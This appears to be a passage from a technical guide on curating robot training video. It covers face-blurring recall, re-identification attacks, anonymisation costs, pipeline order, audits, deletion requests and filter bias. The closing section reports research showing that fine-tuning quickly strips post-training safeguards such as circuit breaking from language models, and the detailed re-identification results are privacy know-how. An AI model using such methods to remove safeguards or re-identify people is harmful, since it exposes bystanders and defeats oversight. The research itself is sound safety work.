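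| | RoboCap detector, 0.05 false alarms per frame | RoboCap detector, 0.2 | RetinaFace, 0.05 | RetinaFace, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 77.3% | 87.7% | 25.1% | 29.8% |
| Smallest faces (24–32 pixels) | 51.1% | 69.8% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Outer quarter of the image | 71.2% | 85.1% | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Eye-level camera pair | 78.9% | 88.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Precision, all faces | 92.4% | 77.4% | 79.6% | 54.0% |

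The public release used the stricter setting, with 0.05 false alarms per frame. At that setting, the detector misses 227 of 1,000 faces before any tracking, whereas RetinaFace would miss 749.

The smallest faces in the test are 24 to 32 pixels wide. With a focal length of about 600 pixels, a face 15 cm wide appears that size at only about 3 to 4 m, roughly the distance across a small shop.

RetinaFace did far better on other head-camera footage, so recall on one camera is weak evidence of recall on another. Greene, Balas and colleagues (2024) describe more than 240 hours of everyday video in *The Visual Experience Dataset*. RetinaFace found over 87% of faces in an audit of their most difficult material and over 99% in a sample of 150 typical frames. Their lenses were narrower than the RoboCap's fisheyes, and they didn't report how many false alarms they accepted.

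The same caution applies to EgoBlur, Meta's free blurring tool for first-person video. *EgoBlur* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports over 90% recall on difficult benchmarks. For the second generation, Meta sets a separate threshold for each camera on its research glasses and advises users to match the model to the device. Human Archive ran that version on footage from its six-camera cap and lowered the threshold from 0.674 to 0.3, because a wider lens makes faces smaller and lowers the detector's confidence scores. The adjustment is sensible, but the dataset's documentation doesn't give the resulting recall. Before choosing a threshold, a developer should label a few hundred faces from each camera and count the misses by face size.

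### Following a face through the video

A customer who stands at a counter for three seconds appears in 90 frames from one camera. If a detector with 77% recall missed frames at random, about 20 of the 90 would show the face clearly, and one clear frame can be enough to recognise somebody. Random misses are easy to repair because there is nearly always a detection a frame or two away. The software links detections that are close together in neighbouring frames into a track and fills the gaps. Hughes and colleagues also extend tracks forwards and backwards, which can cover the moment when a customer is still turning towards the camera.

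A box copied from the last frame into the next has to move with the image. When the wearer's head turns at 60 degrees a second, the picture shifts by about 21 pixels per frame, which is almost the full width of the smallest faces.

*EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, adds a second pass to catch the side-on and partly hidden faces that EgoBlur misses. Another detector finds anything that matches the word "face". A segmentation model, SAM2, then tracks each face forward and backward through the video and outlines it pixel by pixel.

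Tracking can't recover a face that the detector never finds. If a co-worker stays 4 m away for the whole clip, their face is about 24 pixels wide in every frame. A recall of 51.1% for such faces could mean that the detector finds each one in about half of its frames, so tracking would recover nearly all the misses. It could also mean that the detector finds about half of these people in every frame and never finds the rest, so tracking would recover none. The actual pattern is probably between these two. If two thirds of the 227 missed faces had a detection in a nearby frame, tracking would reduce the number missed to about 76.

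Hughes and colleagues give recall only for the detector, so the share of faces still visible in the released video is unknown. To measure it, a reviewer would follow a few hundred bystanders from their first frame to their last and count how many have a clearly visible face in at least one frame. On a calibrated rig, detecting a face in one camera narrows where to look for it in the others.

### How far to enlarge the box

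The RoboCap pipeline enlarges each box by 15%, to keep the blur off nearby hands. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) compares several tools for street footage, three of which enlarge their boxes by 15%, 20% and 30%.

The margin matters because a detection can count as correct and still fit badly. The recall figures above require an overlap of at least 0.3, where overlap is the area that the detected and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If the detected box has the right size but sits too far to one side, so that it covers only a share $x$ of the face, the overlap is

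$$\frac{x}{2-x}.$$

An overlap of 0.3 corresponds to $x=0.46$, so more than half of the face could be uncovered, and a 15% margin wouldn't hide the rest. Few detections are that bad. When Hughes and colleagues required an overlap of 0.5, which corresponds to covering two thirds of the face, recall fell only from 77.3% to 73.4%. Still, about 4 faces in 100 count as found although the box fits loosely.

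### Blurring, re-encoding and keeping the original

Larger faces should get a stronger blur. A Gaussian blur with a radius of 7 pixels hides the features of a 40-pixel face but leaves a 300-pixel one fairly easy to recognise. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) used a radius of one eighth of the width of the face's bounding box, or about 37 pixels for the larger face. A solid fill removes everything inside the box but leaves a hard-edged patch that never occurs in real life.

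The blur has to be written into the pixels, because anyone who receives the original video with a separate mask can ignore the mask. Human Archive blurs the pixels and supplies no mask. Hughes and colleagues re-encode each video from the blurred frames and don't distribute the originals. Thumbnails and preview images need blurring too, because software often creates them before the blurring runs.

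Destroying the original footage is safest for the people in it, but it rules out running a better detector later or recalculating hand positions from clean images. A company that keeps the original still holds personal data, whatever it has published. *HABIT*, a dataset of people interacting with robots, keeps its raw recordings encrypted, logs every access and reviews permissions each quarter. A fixed deletion date would be a useful addition.

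### When a blur covers the hands

In head-camera video, a face detector's false positives are often hands or the objects they hold. Lowering the detection threshold finds more faces but also produces more of these false positives. The counts below are calculated from the RoboCap detector's recall and precision.

| Setting | Faces missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 false alarms per frame | 227 | 64 |
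| 0.2 false alarms per frame | 123 | 256 |

The lower threshold finds 104 more faces and adds 192 false blurs. A median RoboCap-10k episode has 534 frames from each camera, so on average about 27 of them would contain a false blur at the higher threshold and 107 at the lower one. Over the 6.5 billion frames in the corpus, those rates would produce about 325 million and 1.3 billion false blurs, respectively. Tracking can add more, because when the detector mistakes a knuckle for a face, tracking extends the blur into neighbouring frames.

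One remedy is to use two confidence thresholds. Only a high-confidence detection can start a track, but weaker detections can then continue it. The software can also send any track that overlaps a known hand position to a reviewer. It shouldn't delete these tracks automatically, because the person may be touching their face.

False blurs also limit later repairs, because even a better hand tracker run on the released video would lack detail wherever a hand was blurred. Hand tracking should therefore run on the original footage, before blurring.

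Even a correct blur can cause the same damage, for example in a hair salon, where the customer's face is next to the scissors. Human Archive's 13 hair-salon clips make up 2.4 of its 23.9 hours. In RoboCap-10k, personal care and animal services account for 2.1% of the footage, or about 210 hours. A pixel-accurate outline like the one in *EgoEMS* helps because it can leave a hand in front of the face unblurred. If the task depends on the face itself, as in applying make-up, the only good option is to get the customer's consent and restrict access to the clip.

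### Recognising people without their faces

Blurring faces doesn't stop software from recognising people. In 2020, Dietlmeier and colleagues blurred the faces in five collections of surveillance images and tested six systems that match pictures of the same person across cameras. On average, the top match was correct 66.7% of the time with the original images and 65.5% with blurred faces. After retraining on blurred images, the figure was 66.3%. They presented this as good news for researchers who want to publish such datasets, since the matching systems still work. But it also means that the blur gave the people in the pictures almost no protection against these systems. Many of the faces were already tiny, so the systems probably matched people mostly by their clothes and body shape.

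A newer test gives a similar result for video. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) altered the people in 50 clips from a collection of human-centred footage, using several methods. An attacker with a picture from the first 40% of an original clip had to find the same person among the altered clips, using only the last 40% of each. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

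| Treatment | Matched by body and clothes | Matched by face | Matched by gait | People still detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% | – |
| New face only | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% | 96.2% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 81.3% |
| Whole person filled with grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% | 8.1% |
| Whole person regenerated (MOSAIC) | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 89.5% |

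Replacing only the face had no effect on matching people by their bodies. Even blurring the whole person left most people recognisable, presumably because the colours of their clothes showed through.

The attacker in this test compared moments from the same clip, so each person's clothes were the same throughout. The result shows that software can link a bystander's appearances within a recording, and probably over a working day, but not that it can recognise the person a year later in different clothes. As with motion tracks, identifying the person by name requires a labelled sample, such as a photo that a colleague posted from the same shift.

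Footage of bystanders can also weaken the privacy of camera wearers. When Li and colleagues added outside footage they had matched to a wearer, they guessed the wearer's demographic group significantly better. If two people on one production line both wear cameras, each supplies such footage of the other.

### Replacing people with generated ones

MOSAIC, the method in the last row of the table, replaces each person with a generated one who performs the same action. It works in three stages:

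1. A segmentation model outlines everyone in the video. A vision-language model then checks whether each outline is a real person, a picture of a person or a shadow. Uncertain cases count as real, since a missed person is worse than an unnecessary replacement.
2. A language model describes the people in the clip, and a fixed rule picks a new identity with a different age group, build, skin tone and outfit.
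3. A video generator fills the outlines with someone who fits the new description. It never receives the original pixels inside the outlines, so it can't copy them.

The second part of the first stage would also be useful for robot data, because a face printed on a bag of rice doesn't need hiding.

The benefits were smaller in first-person video. On 49 clips from two recordings of museum visits, MOSAIC reduced matching by body from 29.4% to 12.2% and matching by face from 26.2% to 17.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for the face results overlap, so that improvement may be partly due to chance.

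Chen and colleagues didn't train a robot on the altered video, and training on it would probably cause problems. The generated people don't move exactly like the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical body positions, MOSAIC scored 0.54, compared with 0.91 for replacing only the face. If a generated hand reaches 10 cm to the left of where the real one did, the robot's recorded reaction no longer matches the picture. The segmentation model might also outline the wearer's own hands, and the generator would then repaint the part of the image that the action labels describe. If the generator handles each camera separately, a bystander could look different in the left and right images, which would break stereo matching on that person.

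Generating a clip of up to 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels took a median of 409 seconds on one high-end graphics card. An hour of footage from six cameras has 648,000 frames, which would take that card about 38 days to process. Most frames may not need processing, but regenerating people across a large corpus is still impractical.

Dropping every clip that shows a person takes much less work and removes the identities completely, but it could remove a great deal of data. The RoboCap detector's recall and false-alarm figures imply that its test frames contained about 0.8 faces each. Hughes and colleagues may have chosen face-rich frames for the test, but if the corpus is similar, few clips would remain. The filter would remove most footage of shops, restaurants and salons and keep footage of solitary work.

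### What blurring costs in training

A model trained only on blurred faces might fail on unblurred ones. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) trained models to find people in altered images, then tested them on unaltered ones.

| Treatment of the training images | Outlining people in street scenes | Locating body joints in everyday photos |
|---|---|---|
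| None | 35.0 | 65.2 |
| Blurred faces | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| Generated faces | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Blurred bodies | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Generated bodies | 20.3 | 15.6 |

The scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect. Blurring faces did not lower the score in street scenes, where most people are small. In everyday photos it lowered the score by almost 12 points, and Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that the model learned to treat blur as a sign of a person. Altering whole bodies lowered scores far more in both kinds of image, even with generated replacements. The generator was a 2023 model that worked on single images, so current ones might do better.

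Robot policies may depend less on faces. *HABIT* provides the most direct test so far. Its dataset contains 164 hours of a two-armed robot working across a table from a person, and the team blurred the faces before publishing it. They fine-tuned π0.5, a public VLA, on six tasks, once with the original videos and once with the blurred ones, and ran each version 20 times per task with a real person.

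| Task | Original faces | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting dishes so that the person can lay a napkin | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Dusting a shelf as the person clears it | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting waste alongside the person | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Packing boxes alongside the person | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Serving the doughnut the person points at | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Putting bread in the container the person points at | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

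The results never differ by more than one trial, and the blurred version was never worse. But 20 trials can hide a substantial loss. With success rates $p_b$ for blurred and $p_o$ for original data, and $n$ trials each, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_b-p_o)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)+p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}.$$

For sorting waste, this gives a difference of 5 points plus or minus 29, so blurring could lower the success rate on that task by as much as 24 points. Pooling all six tasks gives 95 successes out of 120 with blurred faces and 91 with original ones. The interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 14, so a large overall effect is unlikely, but a loss of a few points remains possible. The team trained each version only once per task, so the interval also leaves out variation between training runs.

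The tasks also favour blurring, because the robot could do them by watching the person's arms and body. A robot that must tell where someone is looking, or whether they have noticed it approaching, needs information from the face. A developer could estimate head and eye direction before blurring and store it as a label. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning. A world-action model trained on blurred video will presumably predict blurred people, and nobody has measured whether that affects its actions.

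Changes to the rest of the body did lower the success rate. Across the six tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 75.8% of trials with a familiar person in familiar clothes, 65.0% when the person wore a new colour and 64.2% with new people of a different build. This is another reason to be careful with anonymisation methods that alter the whole person.

### Voices, screens, documents and motion

Voices are a problem only in the few recordings that need sound. Software can detect speech in these recordings and silence those passages. Changing a voice's pitch is a poor substitute because the words remain, and people often say names and addresses.

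Screens and documents need a different detector. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023) describes an early approach that withheld any image in which software found a screen. This is too strict for robot training data such as RoboCap-10k, which has about 340 hours of digital and other workplace tasks. It is better to find the text in each frame and blur names, card numbers and addresses, while leaving buttons and product labels readable. *EgoVeil* (2026) notes that fixed categories of sensitive content don't capture differences between people and situations, and its system also uses a person's earlier decisions about what to hide. For a large corpus, it would be more practical to agree on a list of what to hide with each workplace, since a recipe on a kitchen wall may be harmless in a school canteen but a trade secret in a factory.

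Some headsets also film the wearer's eyes, and the iris pattern can identify a person. Greene and colleagues restricted access to the original eye videos and published slightly blurred versions in which software can still track the pupil.

Published motion tracks can identify people by how they move, and blurring the video does not change the tracks. The *Outlook* survey mentions a method that adds small disturbances to a video so that software can no longer recognise the wearer from head motion, without affecting tasks such as recognising objects. In robot data, however, the head track is used to convert hand positions into world coordinates, so any disturbance large enough to hide the wearer may also spoil the action labels. Leaving contributor codes out of the release and controlling access to the tracks are more practical.

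### Removing identity and removing people

*HABIT* also provides the strongest argument against dropping every clip with a person in it. For four of the six tasks, the team recorded a second set of about 200 demonstrations with the same robot, workspace and operator, but with nobody else present. They trained π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on each set, then tested all the policies with a person at the table.

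On the two tasks where the person and the robot worked side by side, both models collided with the person far more often after training on the empty-table demonstrations. These demonstrations had no technical faults or unsafe behaviour, but they never showed a person's arm reaching into the robot's path, so the models had no example of how to respond.

After training with a person present, π0.5 moved out of the way in all 92 cases where the person's arm entered its workspace, though with only 92 cases the true collision rate could still be about 3%. GR00T N1.6 yielded less often, in 89% of 47 cases when sorting waste and 95% of 63 when packing boxes. When two people worked at the table, which the training data never showed, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 cases. Both collisions happened while the two people were moving at the same time.

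How the operators responded to a person also affected whether the policy learned to avoid people. In an early version of the waste-sorting task, the operators stopped the arm where it was when a person came close, and the resulting policy often hit the person. The team then told the operators to pull the arm back instead, and the new policy learned to avoid the person. The team observed this during development, published no counts and doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that a stopped arm stays in the person's way, so stopping slightly late can cause a collision, whereas retreating leaves more room for error. Idle filters and motion scores should therefore not be applied to segments where a person is within reach of the robot.

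A corpus also needs recordings without people. A policy that had learned to wait for someone to point at a container kept waiting when nobody was there. Training on both kinds of recording together gave the best results on both tasks tested, with or without a person present.

Removing someone's identity is therefore a different operation from removing the person. For robot training, the developer usually wants the first without the second:

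| Who is in the clip | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Someone sharing the robot's or wearer's workspace | Blur the face, and keep the body, hands and timing intact |
| Someone whose face is part of the task | Use with that person's consent, under restricted access |
| A passer-by in the background | Blur the face, or fill the whole body with grey if being recognised could harm them |
| A patient, or anyone else in a sensitive place | Withhold the clip |

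Human Archive left out 35 hospital clips out of 519, although it kept them for internal use. Grey fill should be used rarely, because the results for blurred and masked bodies suggest that a model trained on many grey fills could become worse at noticing real people. A clip with blurred faces may still be personal data, because a body and its movements can identify someone.

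## Putting the steps in order, keeping records and checking the result

It helps to settle the order of the curation steps before the first batch arrives, because many of them depend on each other. Blurring a video before the hand tracker runs can spoil the action labels, but sending the video to an outside captioning service before it is blurred lets that company see everyone's faces.

### A recommended order

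| Step | Material it uses | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent and provenance | Forms and delivery records | Nobody should process footage that the developer may not use |
| 2. File integrity and duplicates | Original files | Costs little and avoids later work on broken or repeated files |
| 3. Clocks and calibration | Original video and logs | Errors here make every estimated hand position wrong |
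| 4. Motion estimation | Original video | A blur may cover the hands |
| 5. Anonymisation | Original video | More people and outside companies handle the footage after this |
| 6. Captioning | Blurred video | Later checks depend on knowing the task |
| 7. Action checks | Logs, hand tracks, captions | A caption can explain a long pause |
| 8. Safety review | Blurred video, originals on request | Reviewers don't spend time on clips with broken actions |
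| 9. Scoring | Whatever the policy will train on | Broken clips would distort scores that compare demonstrations |
| 10. Mixture weights | Counts and scores | The proportions depend on what is left |

Teleoperated data mostly skips step 4, because the robot logs its own motion.

An early check can reject a whole session, but cutting out short segments should wait until motion estimation is complete. For RoboCap-10k, Hughes and colleagues calculate the path of the wearer's head from the entire session, because the software can correct accumulated drift whenever the wearer returns to a place. The result is about twice as accurate as the estimate available during recording. Cutting five dull minutes out of the middle would break the path in two and lose some of the return visits used to correct drift. Footage from a toilet or a changing room should still be removed immediately, even if this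 makes the estimate less accurate.

From step 5 onwards, each check can write its decision to a list and leave the recording unchanged, as openpi's idle filter does for DROID. The software then applies all the decisions when it builds the training set. This lets a later step overrule an earlier one. For example, if an action check marks a segment as idle because the robot is waiting for someone to move their arm, the safety reviewer can restore that segment.

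Deng and colleagues use a similar order for their assembly data. They synchronise the streams, remove invalid segments, choose which parts to sample, add captions and then deal with anomalies. Hughes and colleagues describe their checks for complete streams and duplicates only after motion estimation and manual segmentation. A late check is useful because cutting and converting files can introduce new faults, but also running the same check when files arrive would avoid processing those that were already broken.

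Their duplicate check compares a file fingerprint, a content signature and the recording metadata. A fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes finds exact copies, but it changes if someone re-encodes the video. A signature calculated from the images can still match after re-encoding. If the matching is too loose, the check will also delete genuine repetition, such as a seamstress sewing the same seam 200 times a day.

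When two checks don't depend on each other, the order is a matter of cost. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ per hour of footage and rejects a share $r_A$, and check B has the corresponding values $c_B$ and $r_B$. Running A first costs $c_A+(1-r_A)c_B$, and running B first costs $c_B+(1-r_B)c_A$, so A should go first when

$$\frac{c_A}{r_A}<\frac{c_B}{r_B}.$$

A duplicate check that costs 1 yuan an hour and rejects 5% has a cost-to-rejection ratio of 20. A human review that costs 50 yuan an hour and rejects 10% has a ratio of 500, so it should come later even though it removes more. The consent check stays first whatever it costs.

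### Who sees the unblurred footage

Hand trackers and face detectors need the original pixels, but a developer can run both on its own computers. Captioning often involves another company, so faces should be blurred first, since they rarely help to describe a task. Hughes and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, to generate captions from the two front cameras. In describing this step, they don't mention whether the frames were already blurred.

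Blurring frames can make captions slightly worse, since a blur applied by mistake may cover the object in someone's hand. A developer can measure this by using a model on its own machines to caption a few hundred clips with and without blurring, then comparing the results. Captions also need their own privacy check, because a model may copy a name from a badge or an address from a letter that the face blur left readable.

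Some people have to see faces, including the annotators who mark them to train the face detector. They should work on a system that doesn't allow downloads.

A safety reviewer has to see where people are and what their hands are doing. Blurring faces doesn't interfere with that, but filling a whole body with grey can hide a hand next to a blade, so any grey fill should wait until after the safety review. Occasionally the reviewer also needs to see a face, for example to tell whether a bystander noticed the robot. The reviewer can then request the original clip, and the system should log who opened it and why.

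### What a usable hour costs

Processing footage seems to cost several times as much as recording it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* reports that an unnamed industry expert told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to process. This is one person's estimate, but it is good enough for a rough calculation.

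The example below is illustrative. It uses invented loss rates and a processing cost of 600 yuan.

| Check | Loss | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw footage | – | 1,000 |
| Consent and provenance | 3% | 970 |
| File integrity and duplicates | 8% | 892 |
| Clocks, calibration, tracking and actions | 20% | 714 |
| Safety review | 2% | 700 |

Each percentage applies to what the previous check left, so the final share kept is $0.97\times0.92\times0.80\times0.98\approx0.70$. If the developer processes everything before checking anything, the total cost is $1{,}000\times(100+600)=700{,}000$ yuan, or about 1,000 yuan per hour kept. Running the first two checks before processing removes 108 hours, which saves about 65,000 yuan and lowers the cost per hour kept to roughly 910 yuan.

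The calculation counts no work for those two checks, which is optimistic for consent. 易 found that an order for data may pass through several subcontractors before it reaches the person wearing the camera, and someone has to trace the consent forms back through all of them.

Yields can also be much lower than 70%. In *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (张, 2026), a vice-president of JD Technology recalls that a year earlier, eight hours of teleoperation produced one usable hour. At that rate, each usable hour costs eight hours of wages, rent and electricity. The newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates the labour cost of one hour of robot data at 265 to 2,244 yuan, based on disclosures by the robot maker AgiBot.

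A yield means little unless the seller says which hours it includes. 易 notes that the hours recorded, the hours a platform approves and the hours a client accepts are three different totals. Clients sometimes return footage that has passed the vendor's checks, after the vendor has paid to process it. The going price for data collected without a robot is 100 to 300 yuan an hour, far below the expert's processing cost. Perhaps the cheaper footage gets much less processing, or some vendors are selling at a loss. A buyer should ask which of the ten steps the price includes.

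### Auditing a random sample

In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, robot makers say the quality of purchased data is inconsistent, so buyers need their own checks and their own definition of a fault. 张 quotes four tests of valid data from the head of Mifeng, a large Chinese data company, none of which concerns consent or danger: meaningful actions, a stable frame rate, positions whose accuracy can be verified, and varied scenes.

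By the rule of three, a reviewer who watches 300 randomly chosen episodes and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. Episodes in RoboCap-10k average 26 seconds, so this audit takes a little over two hours. But a 1% fault rate would still leave about 13,800 faulty episodes among the 1.38 million in that corpus.

Accepting a delivery only if all 300 episodes are clean would reject a very good batch, with a true fault rate of 0.1%, 26% of the time. A fairer rule is to watch 1,000 episodes and allow up to four faults. A batch that passes still has a fault rate below 1% with the same confidence, and the very good batch passes more than 99% of the time. This takes about five more hours of viewing.

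These figures assume that the sampled episodes are independent. Episodes from one session share a camera, a worker and a room, so if one has a fault, the others often have it too. With $m$ episodes from each session and a correlation $\rho$ between them, a sample of $n$ episodes carries only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten episodes from each of 30 sessions, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 55 independent episodes, and finding no fault then shows only that the rate is below about 5.5%. Taking one episode per session avoids the problem.

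A random sample also gives very little information about small groups. Construction and masonry make up 1.3% of the hours in RoboCap-10k, so a sample of 300 episodes would include about four from that group. Auditing 300 episodes from each of the 18 task families would take 39 hours, which is still very little work compared with processing 10,000 hours of data.

An audit has to come after the last change to the pipeline. Hughes and colleagues had people check the captions for 1,000 hours of video, but they used the results to tune the captioning, not to correct the released captions. Finding the error rate of the released captions would require a new sample.

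### Searching for rare dangers

Suppose ten episodes in the corpus show a worker reaching across a spinning blade. If a reviewer watches a random share $f$ of the corpus, the chance of missing all ten is $(1-f)^{10}$. To get this down to 5%, the reviewer would have to watch $f=26\%$ of the corpus, or about 2,600 hours, and would most likely still find only two or three of the ten.

Searching where danger is likely is far more efficient than sampling at random. A developer can search the captions for mentions of blades, heat and chemicals, look for images that resemble known dangerous scenes, and follow up every alert in the robot's log. Suppose a corpus of this size contains 100 dangerous clips, and 80 of them are among the 20,000 clips whose captions mention these hazards. A random sample of 3,000 clips from the whole corpus would probably contain none of the dangerous clips, while a random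 3,000 from the 20,000 would contain about 12. One person could watch all 20,000 in 145 hours.

Comparing two different searches gives an estimate of how many dangerous clips both have missed. If a caption search finds $A$ dangerous clips, an image search finds $B$, and $C$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{AB}{C}.$$

If a search of the captions finds 40 clips, a search of the images finds 30, and 20 clips appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the searches have found 50 clips, so about ten are probably still in the data. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but both tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the estimate too low.

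A targeted search can't replace the random sample, because the share of dangerous clips among search results isn't the share in the corpus.

### Recording every removal

A removal record should let somebody reverse the decision, repeat it or explain it two years later. It could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Segment | Clip 48213, frames 310–402 |
| Decision | Removed |
| Reason code | HAND-LOST (tracker lost the right hand) |
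| Tool and version | Hand tracker 2.3, with its threshold |
| Decided by | Software, confirmed by reviewer 17 |
| Date | 4 December 2026 |
| Storage | Restricted, review in 12 months |

If the tool version is on record, a developer who gets a better hand tracker can find every HAND-LOST segment and process it again. The record has to include every reason code that applies to a segment. Otherwise, a segment removed both because the tracker lost the hand and because a consent form was missing could return to the training set once tracking improves.

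Rejecting a clip at step 2 saves the money that later checks would use, but it leaves the clip's codes incomplete because the clip never reaches step 7. A reasonable compromise is to run the later checks on a random 1% of the clips that failed for technical reasons. Clips without valid consent should get no further processing.

Human corrections also belong in the record. When a RoboCap-10k reviewer rejects how a recording was divided, the work goes back to the annotator rather than being silently corrected. Deng and colleagues keep a curation log that lets them trace each corrected movement, and they publish their curation code with a data card, a short document describing the dataset. A common format may be coming. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that China led the approval of an ISO "Humanoid Robot Dataset" standard in April, and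 that a new working group will cover collection, storage, annotation and security.

Removed footage needs a separate store that the training software can't read. The reason code can determine how long each clip stays there. A technical fault might be repairable next year, and a near-miss might be useful for training a safety model, but footage that somebody had no right to record should be deleted within weeks.

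### Following a deletion request

The records also have to connect each person to their clips, each clip to the labels made from it, and each label to the models trained on it. These links guard against planted demonstrations, because a clip that nobody can trace to a known person, device and session is excluded from the training data.

Suppose a baker wore a six-camera hat for three six-hour shifts and now wants to withdraw. At the 70% yield in the cost example, her 18 hours became 12.6 hours of training data, or about 1,740 episodes.

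1. **Person to code.** A staff member confirms who she is and looks up her contributor code in a table stored apart from the videos.
2. **Code to clips.** The code leads to her three sessions, the original files from all six cameras, the 1,740 episodes and the 5.4 hours of removed footage in the restricted store.
3. **Clips to derived data.** Each clip has a list of everything made from it, such as hand and head tracks, captions, thumbnails, quality scores and any copies in audit samples or sets of trusted examples.
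4. **Deletion.** The software deletes all of these, schedules the backups for deletion and recalculates the normalisation statistics and mixture weights.
5. **Clips to models.** Each training run has a record of the exact dataset version it used, so the developer can list the models that learned from her clips. Those models don't change, but the next run will leave her out.
6. **Recipients.** The developer tells everyone who received the clips to delete them too.
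7. **Block list.** The fingerprints of her files stay on a list, so that an old backup or a second delivery from the supplier doesn't bring them back.

The arrangement of the files greatly affects how much data the developer has to rewrite in step 4. RoboCap-10k comes as 412 packages of about 25 hours and 0.3 terabytes each. If the baker's episodes were scattered among them at random, about 406 packages would contain at least one, and the developer would have to rewrite nearly all 127 terabytes. If each contributor's clips were kept together, the developer would have to rewrite only one or two packages. Grouping clips by contributor suits an internal copy, with the training software shuffling the clips as it loads them, but in a public release it would let outsiders see which clips came from the same person.

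A customer who walked into the bakery is harder to help, because she has no contributor code. She can give a place and a time, so the developer needs to index its footage by both. Somebody then has to find her in the original footage. If the developer has already destroyed it, she may not be recognisable in the blurred version.

### What the filters leave out

Even when every single removal is justified, the filters together can remove some kinds of people and work more than others. The likely losses differ by step:

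| Step | Footage it is likely to lose | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Workplaces where people feel free to refuse | Refusals by site and job |
| Duplicates | Very repetitive jobs | Clips removed per worker |
| Motion estimation | One-handed work, fast work, dim rooms | Pass rate by task, lighting and skin tone |
| Anonymisation | Salons, clinics and shop counters | Hours withheld by workplace |
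| Action checks | Careful workers who pause often | Pass rate by worker |
| Safety review | Butchery, metalwork and carpentry | Pass rate by task family |

India and the Philippines supply about two thirds of the hours in RoboCap-10k, while six of its eleven countries supply less than 1% each. Recruitment probably explains most of this imbalance, but comparing each country's raw hours with its released hours would show how much the filters added to it.

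Skin tone could affect a hand tracker's accuracy, because dark hands may be harder to track in a dark room or the tracker may have been trained mostly on lighter ones. A single average accuracy can't show whether results differ by skin tone. Hughes and colleagues report a finger-position error of 4.5 mm for their tracker, but they measured it on 9.2 minutes of motion capture from four sessions, which is far too little to compare groups of people.

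Small gaps add up over several filters. If a group makes up a share $q$ of the raw footage, and filter $i$ passes a share $s_i$ of its clips and $t_i$ of everyone else's, the group's final share $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\prod_i\frac{s_i}{t_i}.$$

If three filters in a row each pass 72% of one group's clips and 80% of the others, that group's share of the data falls from 50% to 42%. Reliably detecting the gap at a single filter takes about 450 clips from each group, ideally from different workers. The developer should also compare clips of the same task under similar lighting. If the gap disappears, lighting was the cause, and better cameras or lamps may fix it. Whatever the cause, the group's workers are underrepresented in the filtered data.

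Skin tone labels are sensitive, so it is best to have annotators rate only a random sample, then keep the totals and delete the individual ratings. The comparison between kept and rejected footage has to happen before the rejected footage is deleted.

Once the developer knows the pass rates, it can partly correct the balance with the mixture weights. If only half of the night-time clips passed, each of those can count twice. The clips that passed may still be the brightest and slowest, so doubling their weight doesn't fully replace the rest. Weights can't help when no clips of a given kind passed. RoboCap-10k accepts an episode only if the tracker follows both hands, so it contains no workers who have one hand. Including them would require a different rule or new recordings.

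## Whether filtering before pre-training beats repair afterwards

Curation takes a lot of work, and a developer could skip most of it by pre-training on everything and repairing the model later. The case for cleaning the data first rests on four claims:

- Later training doesn't fully remove what a model has learned from bad data.
- Repairing a model costs more than filtering its data.
- Some recordings can't wait for a repair, because using them at all breaks the law or harms someone.
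- A fault in a recording spreads into the labels and models that a developer builds from it.

Most experiments bear on whether repair is complete, and the largest ones used language models rather than robots.

### Filtering in language and protein models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge.

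The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo a safeguard added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a gentler test that is more relevant to robots, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models pre-trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal response to dangerous text, quickly stopped working. Customers will fine-tune a robot model whenever they teach it a new job, so they could unintentionally undo a repair made after pre-training.

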